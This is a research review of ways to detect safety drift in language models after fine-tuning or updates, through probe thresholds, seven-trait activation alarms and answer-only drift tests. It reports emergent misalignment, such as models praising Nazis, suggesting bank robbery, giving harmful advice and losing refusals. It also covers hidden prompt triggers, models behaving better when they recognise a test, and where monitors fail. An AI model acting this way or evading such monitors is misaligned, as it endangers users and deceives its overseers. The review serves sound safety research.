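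They trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca and checked the gate every 20 steps against three sets of harmful examples. At each check, they found the threshold that would block 95% of the harmful examples. Early in training, this threshold moved noticeably in all six combinations of model and data set, and then it settled. The gate continued to let through at least 95% of harmless examples in five combinations and more than 75% in the hardest one.

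Harmful and harmless examples therefore stayed largely separable, but the useful boundary between them moved. According to one passage in the paper, the threshold was fixed at the start, but according to the plot captions, it was re-tuned at every check. If the captions are right, the results do not show how well a fixed threshold would have worked.

Shire and Kim's LoRA runs also suggest that the shift happens early. With PKU-SafeRLHF, the false positive rate missed its target by an average factor of about 10 after 25 steps and 4.6 after 100. With Alpaca, the factor was 1.6 after 25 steps, 1.4 after 100 and 1.5 after 400. Shire and Kim had predicted that the damage would grow with training, but it did not. The check is therefore still worthwhile after a short fine-tuning run, and a threshold set on an early checkpoint may be wrong for the finished model.

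### What Google has disclosed about Gemini's probes

Google's probes for cyberattack requests are among the few known to run in a widely used product, so it would be useful to know what Google does with them after a model update. Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors on validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks.

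They tested only changes in the input, such as very long prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. They do not say whether Google refits the probes, remeasures their false positive rate or resets their thresholds when Gemini itself changes. Google may well do all of this without having published it. Shire and Kim, who cite the Gemini work, assume in their study that the model is replaced while the probe stays frozen, and they make no claim about any deployed system.

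Revalidation would be feasible with datasets the size of those Kramár and colleagues report. Their main training set has only 3,175 examples, and their validation data include 8,283 ordinary short prompts. By Berlin's rule, that many prompts would be enough to measure a 0.7% false positive rate to within about a quarter of its value.

They also tested a cascade with two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model judges the rest, about 8% of the total. If an update shifted scores upward, more harmless requests would go to the language model. The extra calls would cost money, but the language model would correct many of the probe's mistakes. If scores shifted downward, some attacks would fall below the lower threshold and pass without reaching the language model.

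## Tracking seven trait directions during harmful fine-tuning

A monitor that screens only requests cannot catch a malicious answer to a harmless request. Some kinds of fine-tuning make models give such answers. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests paired with insecure code, and the model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank.

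The effect is less common than such examples suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice has a stronger effect and can misalign models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

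Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even when the training data does not look harmful. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers to maths problems. As the answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. In a second experiment, the data taught one false fact at a time, and a guard model flagged at most 2.2% of any of these data sets. Filtering training data for harmful content could therefore miss the problem, which is a reason to monitor the model itself during training.

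### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed using persona vectors to track how fine-tuning changes a model's traits. A persona vector is a direction in activation space for a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. Researchers compute it in the same way as the refusal direction, but from answers that show the trait and answers that don't. Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait.

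They also suggested projecting training data onto the vectors before any training, to identify dangerous data sets. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this with two versions of each false fact. One came from a model told to assert the fact, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. The first version caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, yet both had similar projections onto all eight persona vectors tested. Projection could detect that the data was false but not predict how much misalignment it would cause. This is a weakness in screening data before training, and monitoring a model during training may still work. In the experiments with wrong answers, the trained models moved further along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulative scheming as the answers got worse.

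Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI searched for the relevant direction instead of choosing a trait in advance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. In some cases the feature became more active before sampled answers showed any misalignment.

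### From seven directions to one alarm

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into an alarm that runs at every checkpoint. The alarm tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence.

The first step takes place once, before fine-tuning. For each trait t, the researchers write five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it. They combine each with 30 questions, which gives 150 activations on either side, all read at the last token of the input. The trait's direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

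d_t = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

All seven directions come from a single layer, chosen because adding the directions there changes the model's answers strongly without making them incoherent.

The second step repeats every ten training steps. The model reads 115 neutral prompts, such as a question about backpropagation or a request for advice about loneliness, and the researchers average its activations at the chosen layer. Write h̄₀ for this average before training and h̄ₖ for the average at checkpoint k. The change in trait t is

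Δs_t = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d_t / ‖h̄₀‖

If the original average has length 100 and training moves it 20 units against the harmlessness direction, the harmlessness change is −0.2. Dividing by the original length makes changes comparable across models, because their activations differ in size by a factor of up to about 80.

In the third step, a regressor predicts the misalignment rate from the seven changes, and the alarm goes off if the prediction exceeds 6%. The main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the seven changes to sort a checkpoint into a group, then predicts the average misalignment rate of the training examples in that group.

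Nghiem and colleagues obtained those rates by asking the model 72 open-ended questions at each checkpoint. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. The researchers excluded refusals, stray code and incoherent text. With so few questions, one answer can change the label from safe to dangerous. If all 72 answers count, four misaligned ones give a rate of 5.6%, which is labelled safe, and five give 6.9%, which is labelled dangerous.

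The method measures how far the average activation on neutral prompts has shifted along seven fixed directions. It does not measure the safety boundary, because it never compares harmful requests with harmless ones. If the activations for harmful and harmless requests merged, or the direction separating them rotated, the seven measurements would not change as long as the average on neutral prompts stayed in place.

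### Results on unseen training data

Nghiem and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each run used 1,000 examples and produced 13 checkpoints, and they repeated the training with three random seeds. They calibrated a separate regressor for each model on four data sets: insecure code, a mixture containing some answers to harmful requests, bad medical advice, and GSM8K, a set of ordinary maths problems. They tested the regressors on three others: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The 36 test runs produced 468 checkpoints in total, of which 217 were dangerous.

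The forest missed four dangerous checkpoints and raised five false alarms. The AUC in the table measures how well each monitor ranks dangerous checkpoints above safe ones.

| What the regressor reads | Missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, linear regressor | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Evil persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
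| Seven main directions of activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Length of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The choice of traits matters, at least for the forest, which missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints with seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% with seven random directions. But the second row shows that much of the performance also comes from the forest. With a linear regressor, the seven traits had a lower AUC than seven directions taken from the calibration runs' activations. The comparison with the persona vector is also uneven, because that baseline used only 20 prompts per checkpoint instead of 115.

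The three test sets are less independent of the calibration data than they appear. Every run that became dangerous was fine-tuned on bad advice, and one of the two advice sets, like the calibration data, includes medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left the bad medical advice out of calibration and tested on it, the forest missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

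A random forest cannot predict a rate higher than any it was trained on. If none of its calibration checkpoints exceeds 6%, it can never raise an alarm, however far the activations move. A later test is consistent with this explanation. Nghiem and colleagues removed all three advice sets from calibration, which left Qwen and Gemma with no dangerous calibration examples and Llama with three. The forest then missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. When they added narratives that endorse reckless sports to the calibration data, it missed 7.6%. An operator must therefore deliberately misalign a copy of the model before the alarm can work, but the harmful data used to do so need not closely resemble the data the operator fears.

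### When maths training moves a model the same way

A simpler monitor would track movement along one "misalignment direction". To see whether such a direction exists, Nghiem and colleagues took the seven trait changes at the end of each of the 48 calibration runs and computed the axis along which the runs varied most. This axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation. Movement along it mainly means less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking, so it looks like a misalignment direction.

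However, harmless training moved some models along the same axis. In Llama and Gemma, the changes after ordinary maths training and after training on bad medical advice both had a cosine of about 0.98 with the axis, and differed only in size. In Mistral and Qwen, they also differed in direction, with harmless training less closely aligned with the axis. The axis is therefore better described as a common direction of fine-tuning than as a direction of misalignment. This is compatible with *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, in which Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found no general misalignment direction that transfers between misaligned models.

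The distance a model moves along the main axis is not enough to identify dangerous checkpoints either. Two Llama runs moved almost equally far, by about 0.49, but the run on insecure code ended with a misalignment rate of 4.0% and the run on subtly wrong advice ended with 29.2%. The distance is a weighted sum, so different trait changes can produce the same total. Harmlessness has a weight of 0.60 and helpfulness 0.52, so a fall of 1 in harmlessness contributes as much as a fall of 1.15 in helpfulness. The full seven-trait profile distinguishes the two runs. Across all the test runs, a forest given only the distance along the main axis missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

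Seven traits may be more than the task requires. A forest that used only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions as the full version. One that used honesty alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, though Nghiem and colleagues do not report its false-alarm rate. The best traits also varied between models, and a set of three without honesty or corrigibility missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint. Keeping all seven adds almost no computation, since they share the same forward passes.

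The main test barely covered the hard case of a model that moves during training but stays safe, because the only runs that stayed safe used the number sequences, which hardly moved the models. Nghiem and colleagues therefore paired each reckless narrative in the sports data with a safety-conscious one that GPT-4o wrote for the same prompt, and trained separate copies of each model on the two versions. Final misalignment rates were 7.4% to 26.4% for models trained on the reckless version and at most 0.5% for those trained on the safe version.

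In Llama, the safe version moved the seven traits 72% as far as the reckless one, but the predicted misalignment rate was 21% as high. The forest missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones. All six misses were close to the 6% line. This comparison is the best evidence that the forest detects more than the amount of training. However, the two sets of narratives came from different sources, so differences in style may have made them easier to distinguish.

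### How much warning the alarm gives

In the main test, 24 runs became dangerous. The alarm came at the same checkpoint as the behavioural change in 16 of them, earlier in four and later in four, so the median lead was zero. The five false alarms all occurred in runs that later crossed the 6% line, so they look more like early warnings than mistakes. Still, the activations and the answers mostly changed together, at least when measured every ten training steps.

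An alarm that gives no advance warning can still be useful if the developer has kept earlier checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the task. The last checkpoint before misalignment retained 93% of the task performance on average, so a developer who gets an alarm in such a run can go back one checkpoint and lose little task performance.

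Training on bad medical advice may leave less time for a warning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop paper, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical data and saw malicious answers begin at steps 14 to 16, within the first 3% to 4% of training. They tested the model every two steps and had GPT-4.1-mini score its answers for malice and hallucination (invented facts). They report that hallucination rose 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour, and they propose it as an early warning.

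Hallucination rose first in these runs, but the reported lead of 18 checkpoints is doubtful. That lead equals 36 training steps, and malicious answers had already begun by step 16, so the figure must compare points on the curves other than the two onsets. The peaks do not establish the length of the lead either, because their reported ranges overlap (checkpoints 10 to 30 for hallucination and 15 to 40 for malice).

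Hallucination can also rise without malice following. When Park and colleagues trained the same model on flawed maths, its hallucination score passed 60 out of 100 while its malice score stayed below 1. Flawed maths is still not safe training data in general, since Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a 60% misalignment rate in a larger Qwen model trained on such data. Park and colleagues tested one model in two subjects and did not try stopping training early, so rising hallucination is a reason to look more closely but not yet a dependable alarm.

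### Where the calibration failed

The seven-trait alarm worked well on runs that resembled its calibration data. When Nghiem and colleagues changed the conditions one at a time, the results with the random forest were much more uneven.

| Change from calibration | Missed | False alarms | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% | 8.9% missed, 2.6% false alarms |
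| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0% | 7.4% | 0% missed, 5.9% false alarms |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 100% | 0% | 16.4% missed, 0% false alarms |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0% | No reliable setting found |

Under full fine-tuning, the forest still ranked well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its alarm threshold was wrong, which is the same pattern Shire and Kim found in frozen probes. The traits reached their final position within ten steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA, and the forest then predicted rates that were too low. Lowering the threshold removed more than half of the misses, but Nghiem and colleagues chose the new threshold using the test runs' own labels, which an operator would not have.

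The paper extracted new trait directions for the 14-billion-parameter models but reused regressors calibrated on the four smaller models. The reused regressors worked for Phi-4 but failed completely for Qwen, even though the calibration set included a smaller Qwen model. Recalibrating on the larger Qwen's own training runs recovered most of the lost performance.

The misaligned starting point is a more basic problem because the method measures change since the start of training, and a model that begins misaligned may have little further to move. Recalibration did not solve this. Misses fell to 21% and false alarms to 10% only after the researchers raised the misalignment rate at which a checkpoint counts as dangerous from 6% to 22%.

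Longer training caused the opposite error, false alarms. Over 626 steps on Alpaca, none of the four models became misaligned by the 6% standard, but their activations kept drifting. An alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of these checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues replaced it with one that also uses the step number and the average speed of the drift, and added a long harmless run to the calibration data. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on financial advice, and its false-alarm rate on Alpaca was zero for three models and 2.8% for Gemma. The seven-part profile did not help. A linear classifier that combined it with the step number flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

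Even rewording the prompts that define the traits disturbed the calibration. After GPT-4.1 paraphrased them, the AUC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984, but the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

### Damage that neutral prompts can miss

Alpaca counts as harmless in these tests, although it weakened refusals in several of the experiments described earlier. This is possible because the 72 questions do not test whether a model will help with a harmful request, and the scoring discards refusals. A model could stop refusing altogether and still have a misalignment rate near zero, so the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests after the update.

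Misalignment can also depend on cues in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the format of the insecure-code data, the rate rose to 22.3%. Further training on harmless conversations left a similar trigger in place.

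A monitor that averages activations over neutral prompts could miss such a model, and so could the behavioural test that supplies its labels. Nghiem and colleagues did not test this case, but Li and colleagues' results give reason to expect the problem. They found that the further an evaluation question lay from the training data in the original model's activation space, the fewer evil answers the model gave to it after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Adding some prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data would be an easy precaution, though the regressor would need recalibrating.

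### Cost per checkpoint

At each checkpoint, the monitor runs the model on 115 prompts without generating any text. The behavioural test requires 72 written answers of up to 600 tokens each, plus 144 calls to GPT-4o, two per answer. If a prompt averages 30 tokens and an answer 300, the monitor processes about 3,500 tokens and the behavioural test about 24,000, roughly seven times as many. The difference in compute is larger still, because the monitor can stop at the layer it reads, while generating an answer requires running all the layers for every new token. At an assumed 700 tokens each, the GPT-4o calls add about 100,000 tokens, processed by a much larger model.

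Calibration offsets much of this saving at first. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model 12 times and applied the full behavioural test at all 156 checkpoints. An operator who copied this design would have to monitor more than 156 further checkpoints, or 12 runs of the same length, before saving any behavioural tests overall. The design could suit a company that fine-tunes the same model every week for different customers and uses the alarm to decide which checkpoints get the full behavioural test. For a developer who updates a model twice a year, testing the answers directly would take less work.

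## Measuring drift from answers alone, with reasoning on and off

Testing answers is also the only option for people who cannot see a model's activations, such as a company that uses the model through an API, which returns only answers. The company can ask questions before and after an update and compare the replies, but replies vary from one attempt to the next even if the model has not changed.

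*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) works out how small a change a test based on answers alone can detect. The experiments also revealed a problem that better statistics cannot fix. A model trained on mostly harmful medical advice gave nearly normal answers when it reasoned first, and much worse ones when Kaplan switched its reasoning off.

### Paired answers

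Kaplan tests three tendencies. Thirty questions test self-interest by checking whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task does not require. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified by its operator. Each question has six paraphrases, giving 180 prompts for each of these two tendencies. The third set consists of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. A separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, sorts the answers into categories. Only one category counts as aligned, and it excludes hedged answers.

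Write aᵢ = 1 if the answer to prompt i is aligned and 0 if it is not. The drift over n prompts is

drift = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ,after − aᵢ,before)

A negative drift means the model has become less aligned. Drift compares both versions on the same prompts, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out, and a question that both versions always fail adds nothing to the result. Paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, so they are not independent evidence. In Kaplan's data, this similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Kaplan therefore computes confidence intervals by resampling whole questions.

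Scoring each tendency separately also matters. In a preliminary run on seven tendencies, training on harmful advice moved the overall score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but self-interest alone worsened by about 18 points.

### Two samples of an unchanged model

The null test checks how much drift the method reports when the model has not changed. Kaplan put every prompt to each model twice and compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points in either direction, and the average signed difference over 40 comparisons was 0.6 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance.

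In the self-interest comparisons, the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variance, while inconsistent scoring accounted for only 2% to 16%. Adding more questions would therefore improve the test more than using a better scorer.

Kaplan argues that a scorer's mistakes mostly cancel because the same scorer grades both versions. This holds for mistakes that add the same amount to both scores, but a scorer that misses a fixed share of the bad answers makes the drift look smaller. Kaplan's classifier recognised only 77% of the medical answers known to be harmful, so a true rise of 40 points in the rate of harmful answers would appear as about 31.

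### The smallest drift a test can detect

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that a test would detect 80% of the time. The usual two-sided test at the 5% level reports a change when the measured drift exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true drift is exactly that large, random variation puts the measurement below the line half the time. Reaching 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, so

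minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. If n₁ questions can detect a drift of δ₁, detecting a drift of δ₂ takes

n₂ = n₁ × (δ₁ / δ₂)²

A test that detects 8 points with 30 questions therefore needs about 77 questions to detect 5 points (30 × (8/5)² = 76.8) and 120 to detect 4.

The smallest detectable drift also depends on where the model starts, because a model that nearly always gives the same kind of answer produces little noise. With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect a self-interest drift of about 3 points in a model that started at 95% aligned, but the drift had to reach 6.5 to 11 points in models that started at 63% to 85%. With the 35 harmful requests, which had no paraphrases, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points.

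Many published results on emergent misalignment involve much smaller changes. A study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. Thousands of answers to the same eight questions do not meet this requirement because they are not independent.

If a test finds no drift, an equivalence bound shows how large a drift the test could have missed. Kaplan's bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. An interval from −2.9 to +0.9 gives a bound of 2.9 points, which is fairly strong evidence that little changed. An interval from −9.2 to +0.3 also includes zero, but its bound is 9.2 points, so the test could have missed a serious change.

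### Harmful advice in rising doses

To test the instrument on known changes, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Qwen can reason in writing before it answers, and this reasoning can be switched off. Llama has no reasoning phase. Kaplan measured drift against a copy of each model trained only on correct advice, rather than the original model, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself.

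The table's last column shows an internal reading for power-seeking, made with Nghiem and colleagues' trait directions, as a percentage of its value at the highest dose.

| Harmful share | Self-interest drift, Qwen reasoning | Qwen not reasoning | Llama | Harmful medical answers, Qwen reasoning / not reasoning | Qwen's internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 0% / 8% | 20% |
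| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 0% / 25% | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% / 42% | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% / 51% | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% / 54% | 100% |

With 75% harmful training data, Qwen's self-interest score fell by 1.2 points with reasoning on, well within the noise, and by 30.4 points with reasoning off. The weights were the same in both tests. A second scorer, which graded answers from 1 to 7, also missed the change with reasoning on. Its scale left little room to register a change, because 97% of the answers from the copy trained on correct advice already had the top grade.

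Llama behaved like Qwen with reasoning off, and its rate of harmful medical answers rose from 26% at the 75% dose to 53% at the highest dose. Risky financial advice had an even larger effect on Llama and moved its self-interest score by 41 points compared with prudent advice. For Qwen with reasoning on, the difference was only 6 points, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero when Kaplan excluded answers that took no position.

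The internal reading rose steadily and closely matched Qwen's behaviour without reasoning. This match is partly expected, because Kaplan took the readings with reasoning off, before the model had written anything. The reading was also a poor indicator of harm by itself. Training on correct advice alone did not make the model more self-interested, but it moved the reading about twice as far as the additional shift from harmful content.

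Correct advice also had an effect that the dose table doesn't show, because the table uses the correct-advice copy as its baseline. After training on harmless medical answers, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower than the original model's with reasoning off, and 9 points lower with reasoning on, which is within the noise. Llama's refusal rate fell by 19 points. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they match the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues found after training on Alpaca. They also suggest that reasoning can mask this kind of damage too.

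### How much reasoning it takes

Kaplan next limited how long Qwen could reason. At the limit, the software inserted the marker that ends the reasoning phase, and the model had to answer. The copy trained on 75% harmful advice drifted by 20.9 points with no reasoning, 4.7 points with 256 tokens and 4.4 points with 4,096. In more than 80% of the 256-token runs, the model had not finished reasoning when it reached the limit, so even incomplete reasoning removed most of the drift.

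Kaplan also tested replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or one repeated sentence. At the 75% dose, the drift was 22.9 points with no reasoning, about 15 with either filler, and 4.7 with the model's own reasoning. The content of the reasoning matters, but having any text in the reasoning phase may also reduce the drift a little. This second effect is uncertain because filler differed clearly from no reasoning in only one of four comparisons. An earlier attempt with meaningful filler, a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, failed because most of the model's answers were about the trip.

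Kaplan measured the 75% copy without reasoning in three separate experiments and found drifts of 30.4, 20.9 and 22.9 points. The null test does not cover this variation between experiments, because it compares two samples from the same experiment. All three drifts are large, but their spread is a reason to doubt small differences between readings taken on different days.

### Correction or concealment

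Kaplan describes the drift as hidden by reasoning, but reasoning may also correct it. If reasoning leads the model to decline extra power, the user gets a better answer, and nothing harmful has been concealed in that conversation.

The model's written reasoning mostly supports this second interpretation. Kaplan cites work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat during training. In 40% to 80% of that model's misaligned responses, the reasoning was misaligned but the final answer was acceptable. Qwen showed this pattern in fewer than 2% of its replies. At the highest dose, when Qwen's reasoning and answer didn't match, usually the reasoning was aligned and the answer was misaligned. This check is rough because Kaplan had validated the classifier on answers but not on reasoning.

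A third possibility is that the difference looks smaller because both scores are near the top of the scale, where they cannot be far apart. Reasoning improved every copy of the model, including the one trained on correct advice. Converting Kaplan's results into the share of self-interest answers that were not aligned makes the effect easier to see.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Correct advice only | 75% harmful | 100% harmful |
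|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.6% | 36.5% | 55.4% |
| 256 | 6.1% | 10.8% | 26.5% |
| 1,024 | 5.3% | 7.0% | 20.9% |
| 4,096 | 3.3% | 7.7% | 20.2% |

Without reasoning, the 75% copy gave unaligned answers 2.3 times as often as the correct-advice copy. With 4,096 tokens of reasoning, the ratio was still 2.3, although the gap shrank from 21 points to 4. For the 100% copy, the ratio rose from 3.6 to 6.1. By this measure, long reasoning made unaligned answers rarer in all the copies but did not remove the relative effect of the harmful training. The ratios at 4,096 tokens are imprecise because the correct-advice copy gave only about a dozen unaligned answers. With 1,024 tokens, the ratio for the 75% copy was only 1.3.

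The medical questions are better evidence that reasoning corrects harmful advice. The 75% copy gave harmful advice in 42% of its answers without reasoning and in 2% with it. The correct-advice copy gave none in either mode, so the gap between the two copies narrowed only because the 75% copy gave fewer harmful answers.

Two explanations for such a correction remain possible. Reasoning may restore the effect of the original safety training, or the fine-tuning may have changed mainly how the model answers directly, because the training examples contained no reasoning. Kaplan proposes adding reasoning to the same training examples to see whether the protection disappears. If it does, developers who fine-tune on examples with written-out reasoning cannot rely on the model to correct itself.

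The finding that the 75% copy was indistinguishable from the correct-advice copy also depends on which replies Kaplan counted. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded any reply that used up its 8,000 tokens without an answer, then asked again. This happened at least once on 30% of prompts for the correct-advice copy and on 40% for the 100% copy. When Kaplan instead cut off long reasoning and kept the answer, the 75% copy showed a detectable drift of 4.4 points. The harmful training may therefore affect the model's answers mainly when it reasons longest.

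For an operator, reasoning can be said to correct the drift only while it is running, and operators often shorten or disable it to save time and money. The 75% copy would have passed a test with reasoning on, and the drift would have appeared when someone shortened or disabled the reasoning.

### Harmful examples in the prompt

To compare the effect of harmful material in a conversation with that of training, which changes the weights, Kaplan placed 100 medical exchanges before each test question, written as though the original Qwen had given the answers. Even when all 100 answers were harmful, the model's self-interest score stayed within 1 point of its score with correct examples (the equivalence bound was 2.5 points). Training on entirely harmful data had moved the score by 12 points in the same reasoning mode. After the harmful examples, none of the model's own answers to the medical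 test questions was harmful.

So exposure alone did not reproduce the effect of training, but the test used only 100 exchanges, while training used 6,000 examples, each seen twice. Kaplan also ran the test only with reasoning on, the mode in which even a 75% harmful training set had no detectable effect. Repeating it with reasoning off would show whether the exchanges had left a tendency that reasoning corrected.

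The examples did affect whether the model finished answering. With 100 harmful exchanges in the prompt, it ran out of tokens while reasoning and left 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered, compared with none when the examples were correct. Counting unanswered questions requires no scorer and can show that something has changed. It doesn't identify what changed, since fine-tuning on correct advice also made Qwen run out of tokens more often.

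### Changes behind an unchanged API name

The simplest statistic for someone who can see only answers is the disagreement rate between versions. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define it as

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

where x is a request from a fixed test set and g is the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. The statistic identifies exactly which requests need inspection, and it picks up changes that cancel in an average. If an update makes a model answer 10% of requests that it used to refuse, and refuse another 10% that it used to answer, the refusal rate stays the same but D is 20%. As Abbas and colleagues point out, it misses a change in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same.

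The measurement also needs a null test, which compares two samples from the unchanged model. Suppose a model refuses each request in a set with probability 0.9. Two samples from it will disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of requests. If an update lowers the probability to 0.8, the old and new versions will disagree on 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%. Only the 8-point difference between these figures is evidence of a change.

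An early comparison of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version had begun to call almost every number composite, and half the test numbers were composite, so its accuracy was close to 50% regardless of its ability to identify primes. On a different arithmetic task, accuracy fell by 48.4 points, but 67.6% of the answers changed. The additional changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Kaplan reports that Chen and colleagues also found a single version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions, so repetition alone cannot explain changes of this size.

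Users could tell those two versions apart by their dates, but an API name can also refer to whichever version the provider currently uses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) tested a name that OpenAI described as pointing to the GPT-5 version then running in ChatGPT. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns, and GPT-5 graded the replies. In August 2025, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful ones such as pushback by about ten to one. In October, on the same 14 opening prompts, helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones by a margin of the same order of magnitude.

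The August results came from an earlier benchmark run, so a difference in procedure could explain the change, but this is less likely because GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates. Human graders saw a smaller margin in October, about 2.6 to 1. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the ChatGPT interface, with harmful behaviours scoring 12.7 per turn against 7.4. To know how its own product behaves, a company therefore has to test it through the interface its users have.

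API users cannot fully replicate Kaplan's design. They have no copy of the provider's model trained on a harmless version of the same update, so they can detect a change but not attribute it to particular training data. They also need to collect the old model's answers in advance, because it may become unavailable when the new one arrives. Two samples taken before the update provide the baseline and the null test. The scorer should be a fixed model with downloadable weights, since one accessed through an API could change too. Where the provider allows it, running the questions with reasoning both on and off would recover some of the information that activations provide.

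### Models that recognise a test

Any comparison of answers can fail if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Kaplan had two models rate how much each question looked like a test, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. Across the 30 self-interest questions, the rating had essentially no correlation with how far the answers drifted. This is only mildly reassuring, because if nearly all the questions look like tests, the ratings vary little and an effect would be hard to detect.

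Kaplan also counted how often Qwen mentioned being tested in its written reasoning. The original model and the copies trained on medical advice did so on 11% to 15% of prompts. With 100 harmful exchanges in the prompt, the rate was 75%, yet those answers showed no drift. Kaplan takes this as a sign that recognizing the test did not affect the results. It could equally mean that it did, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test would also mention testing often and show no drift.

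If test recognition affected both versions equally, its effect would partly cancel in a before-and-after comparison, as a scorer's constant bias does. But an update can change how often a model recognizes tests. After training on risky financial advice, Qwen mentioned tests on 34% of prompts. Some of its apparent resistance to that training could come from recognizing tests more often, though this can't be confirmed from Kaplan's data.

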